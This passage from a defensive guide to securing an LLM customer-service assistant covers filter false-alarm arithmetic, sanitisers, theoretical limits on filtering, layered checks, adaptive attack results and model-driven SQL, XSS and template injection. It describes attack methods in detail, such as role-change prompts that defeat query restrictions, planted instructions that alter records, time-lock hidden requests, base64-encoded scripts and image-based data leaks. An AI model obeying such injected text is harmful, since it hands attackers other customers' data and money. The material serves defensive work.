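The judge can check a product review by comparing its text with what the customer asked for. It has no trusted request to compare Dana's own messages with, because the customer may be the attacker, so it has to decide whether each message fits the operator's purpose. The judge is also a language model reading possibly hostile text, and that text can include an instruction to approve it.

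### How many alarms are real

A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages sounds accurate. But most of its alarms can still be false if attacks are rare. In this invented example, the shop receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are hostile:

- The filter catches 95% of the 1,000 hostile prompts, which gives 950 true alarms.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which gives 9,990 false alarms.
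- Of the 10,940 alarms in total, 950 are true, or 8.7%.

In general, if h is the share of prompts that are hostile, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of honest prompts that it flags:

share of alarms that are true = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Where attacks are rare, the share of attacks a filter catches at a very low false alarm rate is therefore a more useful measure than its overall accuracy.

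The test data can hide this problem. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) trained and tested classifiers on a mixture of half attack attempts and half sentences from encyclopedia articles. On that mixture, 99% of the hypothetical filter's alarms would be correct. The harmless half also contained nothing like a customer's request. "Please" was among the most frequent words in the attacks, so a classifier trained on this data might learn to flag polite requests from customers.

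Real data can be even more lopsided than the invented example. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses entries from a public contest in which everyone was trying to attack an email assistant. Only 0.8% of entries in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right more than 99% of the time without detecting anything.

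A filter's detection rate is uninformative without the rate at which it rejects safe queries. *Safe responses matter* (2026) tested one filter that rejected every query, whether harmful or safe.

Comparing filters at the same false alarm rate avoids both problems. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect harmful content, using a 5% limit on false alarms. Its own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best model caught 66.1%. A DeepSeek model that had nearly tied with it on a combined accuracy score caught only 46.6%. Even the Iris classifier would be hard for the shop to use at that setting, because if 1,000 prompts in a million were hostile, about 1.5% of the prompts it flagged would be hostile.

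### Deleting suspected instructions

A sanitiser tries to remove the attack and keep the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) released one in October 2025 with their paper *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. It works as follows:

1. The application gives DataFilter the user's request, which it trusts, and some outside text, which it does not.
2. DataFilter, an 8-billion-parameter language model, writes the outside text out again without anything it identifies as a planted instruction.
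3. The assistant receives the request and the cleaned text.

DataFilter uses the customer's request to judge which commands are relevant, because deleting every command would remove useful text. If a customer asks how to wash a cake tin, for example, the assistant needs the product page's instruction to keep the tin out of the dishwasher.

Wang and colleagues trained their model on about 19,000 pairs, each consisting of a request and a text. Each pair appeared once unchanged and three times with an instruction planted at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in between. The correct output was always the text without the planted instruction. They also cut some texts short, because early versions of the model tended to invent an ending.

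Across three benchmarks, the sanitiser DataFilter reduced the average success rate of the strongest attack tested from over 40% to 2.2%. The assistant's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%, the closest measure here to a false alarm rate. With PromptArmor, another sanitiser, 5.9% of attacks succeeded and ordinary performance fell by 4.1%. The attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues expect the most sophisticated attackers to get past DataFilter, as they do past other defences.

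Many tools return structured records, and rewriting a whole record can break its format. In Wang and colleagues' design, the application splits the record into fields, cleans each one separately with DataFilter, and puts the record back together. This preserves the format even if DataFilter makes a mistake in one field.

The shop could use DataFilter on product reviews but not on Dana's messages, because the method assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and any attempt by Dana to override the refund rule would be part of her request. A sanitiser's mistakes are also harder to notice than a classifier's. When a classifier wrongly blocks a message, the customer knows that something went wrong, but if a sanitiser deletes the dishwasher warning, the assistant may tell the customer that the tin is dishwasher-safe.

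### Theoretical limits

Glukhov and colleagues have tried to prove that no filter can fully succeed, starting from Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. The theorem implies that no filter can read any program a user submits and always decide correctly whether its behaviour is allowed, unless the rule allows every behaviour or none. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

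Their second theorem does cover text of limited length, but it concerns a model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter could only give certainty by blocking every reply or none. But no code can reveal a secret that the model never receives, such as the neighbour's order if the shop's database never gives it to the assistant.

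Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about prompts in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In their main example, solving the puzzle means calculating:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra processors do not help. The attack goes as follows:

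1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
2. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random bits.
3. A program that generates ordinary prompts makes many random choices of words. The attacker uses the string to make those choices, which produces an innocent-looking prompt.
4. The target model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

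A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles are secure, that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the model is built to decode the hidden request. Ball and colleagues accept that such a model may seem contrived, but point out that contrived security weaknesses have led to real thefts. They prove a related result for filters that edit prompts, so cleaning prompts instead of blocking them does not remove the limit.

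The theorem shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast outside filter, but not that the shop's model is one of them or that a filter cannot catch most of the attacks customers actually write. It does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, though the operator would then have to ensure that the filter was trustworthy. It also does not cover a menu with 18 possible requests, which has no room for a hidden message. Nor does it affect the refund tool's ownership check, which works even if nobody recognises the prompt as hostile.

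In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit in real models. As they gave several filters more compute, the rate of harmful output fell but levelled off above zero. They identified harmful output by keywords, so some of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

### What to do with a flagged message

Most flags may be false, so how the operator responds to a flag matters as much as the filter. The operator can reject the message, sanitise it, warn somebody, or record the flag and let the message through.

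| Response | If the message is hostile | If the message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The attempt fails, but the attacker learns which wording to avoid | The customer gets no help |
| Clean | The attack fails if the sanitiser removes all of it | The assistant may answer from incomplete text |
| Warn the user | An honest user can stop an attack that someone else planted, but a dishonest one will ignore the warning | The customer loses a little time |
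| Log | The attack goes ahead, but staff may find it later | The customer notices nothing |

Rejection makes most sense when the check is exact or the possible harm is serious. If an image is required, the server can refuse any other file and explain why. Rejecting input based on a classifier's score is riskier, especially when a task has many steps. In Liu's AgentDojo tests, PIGuard flagged about 30% of harmless tool results at its default threshold, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks.

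Adding filters also adds false alarms. If five independent filters each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate messages, and any one of them can block a message, the system will reject about 4.9% of legitimate messages. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a design for government chatbots in which most flags raise a risk score instead of triggering a refusal, and some doubtful cases go to another service. Its error rates are estimates based on other literature, so the design still needs testing.

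An assistant can also help the user rephrase a rejected question. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that looks for related material when it rejects a question as off-topic. If it finds any, it offers reworded questions that the student can click. Its designers have not yet tested this with users. Offering rewordings suits topic checks better than attack detection, because an attacker could use them to get past the check.

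Warnings work best when the user is the potential victim. If Dana pastes in an email with a hidden instruction, the shop can show her the instruction and ask whether she meant to include it. If she wrote the instruction herself, warning staff is more useful, especially before a refund goes out.

Logging a flagged message doesn't inconvenience the customer, but staff have to review it. At two minutes each, the 10,940 alarms in the invented example would take about 365 hours. Staff could start with accounts that have several flags. If false alarms were random, an honest customer who sent ten messages would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of getting two or more. False alarms are not entirely random, however, because a customer whose ordinary way of writing resembles an attack may set off the filter repeatedly. Staff should therefore read the messages before they close an account.

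## Layered checks against attackers who try again

An attacker whose message the shop rejects can reword it and send it again. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means putting several checks between attackers and what they want, so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. Against misuse in cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs separate classifiers around them, and looks for abuse afterwards to disrupt it. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also recommend layers, but warn that defences built for a single point in a system rarely combine well.

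### When two checks miss the same attacks

People often justify layers by multiplying failure rates. Suppose the shop has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, filter A misses 100. If filter B's mistakes are independent of A's, B misses 10% of those 100, and 10 attacks get past both.

But if both filters are small language models trained on similar public examples, an attack that looks harmless to one will often look harmless to the other. Suppose B misses 70 of the 100 attacks that A missed. Then 70 attacks get through, seven times as many, although each filter still misses 10% overall. In general:

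P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the filters fail independently. The shop can't get that term from two separate test reports, so it has to run both filters on the same attacks.

Even that measurement covers only a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who finds one of the 70 wordings can use it every time, so the average miss rate no longer matters.

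### Attackers with no limit on effort

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 recent defences with attacks suited to each one. Their attacks follow a common loop: propose some attacks, score the results, keep the most promising, and use them to improve the next batch. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help.
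- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better attempts.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, in a process modelled on evolution.
- Human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The table gives the highest success rate reported for the automated attacks on each defence.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
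|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| | RPO, which optimises a protective prompt | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
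| Tests the attacker is not meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Meta-SecAlign's rate, for example, was about 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request and checks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

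Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrail detectors and still got attacks past them. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override instructions. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required, and a detector could not flag such sentences without also flagging a lot of legitimate office email.

These results show that none of the 12 defences can be the only protection for something valuable, but they do not mean that nine in ten dishonest customers would get past the shop's filter. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and allowed the attacker large amounts of computing. Their search attack on the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which a sensible shop would never reveal. The human contestants had less information, and as a group they beat every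 defence in the scenarios selected for comparison, whereas the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. However, the group was counted as successful if just one of its hundreds of members succeeded.

Somebody who copies an old attack from a forum is a much weaker opponent, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop some of these attacks. But if one skilled person finds a wording that gets refunds from the shop's assistant and posts it, everyone who reads the post can use it without any skill. The shop should therefore plan for unlimited effort when a single success would be expensive or easy to repeat, and can rely more on filters otherwise.

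### Ten attempts against two small models

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) studied an attacker with limited resources who targeted two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker's goals were 300 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, so the study tested jailbreaks, not attempts to get around a refund rule.

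In the fixed test, each model received one prewritten prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another small model wrote a prompt and revised it in response to each reply, for up to ten attempts in one conversation. A separate classifier decided whether a reply counted as a success.

The defence had two layers:

1. The application hardened the input. It put markers around the user's message, told the model to treat everything inside them as data, and added a reminder of the model's safety obligations at the end.
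2. The application checked the output. It gave the reply alone to the same model in a new context and asked whether it was harmful. If the answer was yes, the user received a refusal.

The table compares this design with no defence and with each half of the input hardening alone. The false refusal rates come from 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so they are far higher than ordinary customers would see.

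| Model and defence | Success on fixed prompts | Success within ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, markers | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
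| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but on Qwen it still failed for nearly half the behaviours. An operator who relied on the fixed test could also have chosen the wrong defence. On Llama, the markers and the reminder performed equally well against fixed prompts, but the markers failed almost twice as often as the reminder once the attacker could try again. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily persuade a model to stop treating text as data than to abandon a safety obligation.

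The figures for Qwen also show how much two similar layers overlap. On fixed prompts, the markers alone let through 60% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model, and the reminder alone let through 69%. If the two had worked independently, together they would have let through about 41%, for an attack success rate of 13.9%. The actual rate with both was 18.3%, only two points lower than with the markers alone. Adding the output check cut the rate to 9.7%.

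Both input measures depend on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. In the adaptive test on Qwen, the attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the behaviours where it had beaten the markers, and on about 44% of the rest (calculated from the totals). The output check has a different weakness. It doesn't see the attacker's message, but the attacker can still ask for a reply in a form that the check won't recognise.

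That difference helps only if the model can recognise harm in its own replies. On Llama, the layered defence did not clearly beat the reminder alone, since the 4.7-point gap could be chance.

False refusals rose by 10 points on Qwen and 18 on Llama compared with no defence, while refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Most of the increase came from the input hardening. The output check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An output check with lighter hardening might therefore be a better trade-off, though Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination against the adaptive attacker.

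To avoid this drawback, an earlier version of the design used a classifier as a gate and hardened only the prompts it flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, which then reached the model with no defence and accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate. The shop can therefore safely use a suspicious score to trigger extra checks, but it should not skip the standard checks when a message gets a clean score.

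### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. For the layered defence on Qwen, p is 9.7% and n is 10, so P is about 64%, but the observed figure was 45.0%. For undefended Qwen, the formula gives 98%, but the observed figure was 74.3%.

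The attacker's prompts may have been weaker than the benchmark's, which could explain part of the gap. Its first attempts succeeded at rates within 7 points of the fixed test, and a starting rate of about 5.8% would produce 45% after ten independent tries. Weaker prompts don't explain the gap for the undefended model, where even a starting rate of 27% would produce 96%. So the attempts were not independent there, and probably not under the layered defence either.

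The likely reason is that some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. Suppose an attack can never succeed for half the behaviours, and succeeds 19.4% of the time on each attempt for the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 9.7%, but ten attempts reach only 44%, because every retry on the impossible half fails. This model is invented, but it comes close to the observed result.

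The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models by attacking them. Strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so the gap between the measured and expected rates grew with the number of attempts.

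The formula can also be wrong in the other direction if an attacker learns a lot from each failure. Bayoumi and colleagues checked this on 100 of the behaviours by hiding Qwen's replies from the attacker and telling it only that it had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 41 behaviours under the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, and the difference could be chance. Most of the attacker's advantage came from having more tries. Explaining why the shop refused a request may therefore help an attacker less than operators fear, although an attacker more skilled than this small model might make better use of the explanation.

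### How well current models resist injection

The newest large models resist injection much better than those in either study, but their published rates mean little without the number of attempts allowed. The table's figures for two OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for two Anthropic models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

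| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct injection | Average per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, direct injection | Average per attempt | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 27.0% |
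| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

OpenAI's own tests use attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses to train its models. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks beat GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of cases. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for the model, perhaps because they were less like the ones used in its training. The Gray Swan rows for the two companies may not be directly comparable either, since the test version and the safeguards may differ.

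OpenAI reports that the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an indirect injection test, compared with 13% for human attackers. Humans had done better than automated search in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, but GPT-Red's result means operators can no longer assume that determined attacks require skilled people.

An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. No attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. The shop can't predict from either perfect result how a model will behave with the shop's own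 refund tool and system prompt.

An upgrade can also weaken one channel while strengthening others. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies text that users paste in themselves as the weak spot. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that developers should plan for. A shop that switched to this model for its better scores would need to retest what happens when Dana pastes in an email from the carrier.

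Many businesses will choose a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has also improved. Testing the finished application need not cost much. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Limiting and noticing repeated attempts

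A cap on messages does little to protect a weak model. Any cap that allows an ordinary conversation also allows ten attempts, which were enough to beat the layered defence on Qwen for 45% of behaviours. A cap helps far more when the model is resistant. If each direct injection had a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker who used all of an account's 480 daily messages would have about a 5% chance of succeeding that day, assuming independence. Hundreds of failed attempts a day would also be easy to notice.

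But a month at that rate would raise the chance to about 76%, so somebody does have to notice. Authentication helps because a login lets the shop add up attempts that an anonymous visitor could spread across new browser sessions. The shop can also require a paid order before an account may use the refund tool, so each replacement account costs money.

The shop could suspend automatic refunds for an account after three flagged messages. If its filter flags half of an attacker's failed attempts at random, the attacker gets an average of six failed attempts before the suspension, or 30 if the filter flags only a tenth. False alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same honest customers, so during a suspension the shop should send refund requests to staff and leave the rest of the account working.

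Failed tool calls are often a better sign of an attack than suspicious wording. If Dana types 4471 instead of 4417, the refund tool rejects the request because the order is not hers, and the shop can ignore one such mistake. Twenty rejections for twenty different order numbers look like someone searching for an order the tool will refund. Staff can also look for one order number that appears with several different stories, or for nearly identical messages from accounts opened on the same day.

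OpenAI similarly uses account history. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Like the shop's extra checks, the flag adds to the protections that already apply to all users.

None of this works well against indirect injection, because the attacker's account may do nothing suspicious after posting a review. Each customer whose question brings up that review gives the attacker another attempt, so the attacker can get 500 attempts from 500 customers without any account exceeding a limit. Natanzi and Tang list throttling and the detection of unusual activity as defences against attackers who send many queries and learn from the answers. Against attackers who plant content, they list provenance labels, approved sources and least privilege. The shop should therefore count alarms by source as well as by account, and withdraw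 a review that sets off alarms in several customers' chats.

### An order of layers for the shop assistant

The shop can arrange its checks so that cheap, exact ones run early and the last barrier does not depend on a model's judgement:

1. Login and attempt counts connect each message to an account's history. They limit repeated tries but do not exempt anyone from later checks.
2. Exact checks of length, characters and file type remove hidden text and keep oversized messages from reaching the more expensive layers.
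3. An input classifier catches copied and careless attacks, and adds to the account's risk score. A clean result does not switch anything off.
4. The assistant itself should be a model that resists injection well in the shop's own tests. Its purpose as a layer is to make successes rare enough that an attacker needs many conspicuous attempts.
5. An output check examines the reply and any proposed tool call. It should not read the customer's message, and it will probably overlap less with the earlier layers if it uses a different model.
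6. Permission limits in the tools check who owns the order and cap the refund, even if the attacker has fooled every model.
7. Monitoring looks across accounts and sessions for attempts that seemed harmless one at a time, and gives staff grounds to suspend a tool or remove a source.

The classifier, the assistant and the output check are all models that an attacker may be able to fool with words, so a fourth model would probably add less protection than its own test results suggest. A limit in ordinary code fails for other reasons, such as a wrong delivery record. If the refund tool can pay out at most $100 per account each month without staff approval, an attacker who fools every model can still take only $100 a month from that account.

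## Treating the model's output as untrusted input

The $100 cap protects the shop only if the model cannot control which customer's allowance a refund uses. If the refund tool took a customer number as an argument, an attacker who had manipulated the assistant could make it enter a different number in each call and draw on many customers' allowances. The code would still enforce the cap correctly for each account the attacker picked.

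The model writes a tool call after reading the context, so anyone whose text reaches the context can influence the call. This is easy to overlook because a tool call looks like the application's own data. At the shop, the people who can influence it include Dana, whoever wrote an email she pastes in, and whoever wrote a product review the model reads. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk about flaws that NVIDIA's testers had seen in deployed systems, Harang (2024) gives the rule as "Treat LLM output as attacker controllable". He advises developers to build every component that acts on the output as if it faced the internet.

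Security researchers call a flaw "taint-style" when untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites several studies that found such flaws in applications built on language models, and concludes that models may become a new source of untrusted input for sensitive operations that already existed.

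### Old web flaws with a new way in

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined eight classic web flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. The flaw usually lies in a component behind the model that already trusts its input, and the model gives outsiders a way to supply that input. For five of the flaws, they found earlier research or public reports that describe how the attack works. They constructed attacks for the other three by analogy and tested one of those.

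| Flaw | Sink | Missing check | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database engine | Nothing limits the queries the model can write | Fixed queries, or a restricted database account plus query checks | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | Browser page | The page treats the reply as code | Encode the reply as text | Documented |
| Template injection | Template engine | The program uses the reply as a template | Keep the template fixed and insert the reply as a value | Documented |
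| Command injection | Command line | The tool runs whatever the argument contains | Permit only listed commands and pass arguments separately | Documented |
| Lookup of another customer's order | Order database | Nobody checks who owns the order | Search only the account's own orders | Documented |
| Unsafe XML | XML parser | The parser opens files that the document refers to | Switch that feature off | Constructed |
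| Forged request to memory | Memory store | The server does not check where the request began | Anti-forgery tokens and origin checks | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | The server's network connection | Nothing limits the addresses the tool can contact | Have the code build the address | Constructed, then tested |

Most of these documented cases are demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks by criminals. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) notes that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and suggests that this may be because disclosure is limited and such systems are new.

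### When the model writes the query

Many applications let a model compose database queries, so that users can ask about anything in the database. LangChain, a popular software library for this, works in three steps:

1. It gives the model the layout of the database and the user's question, and the model writes an SQL query.
2. It runs the query.
3. It gives the model the results, and the model writes a reply.

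In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a job marketplace with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 to translate plain English requests into SQL. Its database connection could read and change every table. With LangChain's standard prompt, attacks that deleted a table, altered records and listed every user's details each succeeded in all 20 attempts. The attacker did not need to know SQL.

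They then added restrictions to the prompt. One told the model never to change data. It withstood a simple request to ignore instructions, but failed every time against a longer message that gave the model a new role. Another restriction gave the model the logged-in user's number and told it to return only that user's records. In an earlier version of the study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), user 1 asked for user 2's email address. The model wrote a query for records belonging to both users at once, which found nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition limiting results to user 1 and returned the address.

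An instruction planted in a job advertisement also made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. When the chatbot could run several queries per question, a planted advertisement could make it change a victim's email address while answering an innocent user's question. The attacker could then use the site's password recovery to take over the victim's account.

To see whether real software had these flaws, Pedro and colleagues hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications installed on local machines. Each analyst had at most three hours per application. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. The code of one application, Dataherald, blocked queries that change data, so neither of the attacks that depended on changing data could work there.

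These tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, though they did not try to improve the prompts. Pedro and colleagues treat a model's resistance as incidental and still want controls outside the model.

### Why prepared statements are not enough

The prepared statement on the shop's order page protects a query that a programmer wrote. If the assistant writes the query itself, a fooled model can produce this:

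`SELECT * FROM orders`

This is a valid query for the whole order book. No value has escaped its quotation marks, so neither a prepared statement nor an SQL sanitiser would stop it. Prepared statements are still necessary wherever the application inserts a user's value into a query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation. Only the last two restrict a query that the model wrote from scratch.

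A read-only role is a database account that can read data but not change it. If the assistant connects through one, the database rejects any deletion, whatever the model writes. But the role still allows a query for every customer's address, because that query only reads data. The permissions that Pedro and colleagues describe apply to whole tables, so an account that can read one customer's order can also read every other order in the table.

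A schema allow-list names the tables and columns that generated queries may use. The shop could include orders and parcels but leave out passwords and payment cards. A query could still read the neighbour's order, because it is in the same table as Dana's.

Query parsing breaks a query into a tree of its parts, which a program can compare with rules. It can require a single read query, for example, and reject any function that isn't on a list. A parser can also rewrite the query. For Dana's account, number 812, it would replace the orders table with a version that contains only her orders:

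`SELECT * FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 812) AS own_orders`

The model's query then runs on that smaller table, so even a request for everything returns only what Dana may see. In tests by Pedro and colleagues, checking a query took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting one took 1.87. A developer has the harder job of listing every table that contains private data and the condition that applies to it. If the shop later adds a table of gift messages and nobody updates the list, the assistant can read everyone's messages.

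### Read-only filters that let writes through

Filters and parsers for generated SQL have a poor recent record. Several failures involve servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a tool for AI agents that accepted only queries beginning with SELECT and rejected those with forbidden words. The filter did not block a form of SELECT in MySQL that saves query results to a file. An attacker who influenced the tool's input could therefore write files on the database server if the database account and the server's settings allowed it.

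A widely copied design runs each query in a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL blocks any changes. Datadog Security Labs found that one server using this design accepted several statements in a single string, so one statement could end the transaction and the next could change data outside it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in its PostgreSQL MCP server in September 2026. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete deny-list that let crafted SQL change data in read-only use. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how an attacker could run operating system commands on some database servers through a copying command that passes data to another program. Both attacks could start from text that the server processed while a legitimate user was logged in. A new version fixed both flaws.

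A parser with an allow-list should do better than a list of forbidden words, but it still has to interpret every query exactly as the database does. Forkast reports that crafted queries got past the parser in another PostgreSQL tool server, and criticises developers for treating such checks as limits enforced by the database. AWS calls a database account with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL arrives. For example, attackers could exploit the second Amazon flaw only if the account had a powerful privilege that a read-only assistant does not need.

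The first recommendation from Pedro and colleagues is to use parameterised queries or fixed interfaces instead of letting the model write SQL. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a real drawback for an analyst's assistant, whose users want to ask questions the developers didn't anticipate, but a minor one for the shop, because a handful of fixed queries covers orders, parcels and returns.

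### Pages, templates and command lines

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a web page, and a victim's browser runs it as part of the site. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case from DeepSeek's chat service. The prompt contained a web page fragment encoded in base64, with instructions to decode it and write only the result. The page rendered the result as HTML, and the browser ran a script in it that could read the user's login token. A filter that searched the prompt for scripts would have found none, because the script was encoded until the model decoded it.

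The fix is to encode the reply just before the page displays it. The page replaces the character that opens a tag with a code for that character, so the browser shows the tag as text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also recommends this. If the shop wants bold type and lists in its replies, the page can permit those elements and encode the rest.

Dana would gain little from running a script in her own browser, but the attack matters when the script comes from someone else's text, such as a planted review, or runs in someone else's browser. If the shop saves chats for its staff to review, a script in a saved reply could run on the staff page with a staff member's login, so that page needs the same encoding as the customer's.

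Encoding tags does not stop leaks through images, which many chat pages load from web addresses in the model's output. A planted instruction can make the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with private text from the conversation added to the end. The browser requests the image automatically, and the attacker reads the text in the server's logs. Testers at NVIDIA still find this flaw in applications, although a researcher published it in 2023. They recommend setting a browser policy that allows images only from listed sites and showing users the full address of any link before they follow it.

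Template engines fill gaps in standard text, such as the name after "Dear". They can also evaluate expressions, so a template is a small program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which an application passed the model's reply to the engine as the template itself. An attacker who got the model to write an expression could run commands on the server. If the shop uses a template for its refund emails, its programmers should write the template and use the model's sentence only to fill a gap in it.

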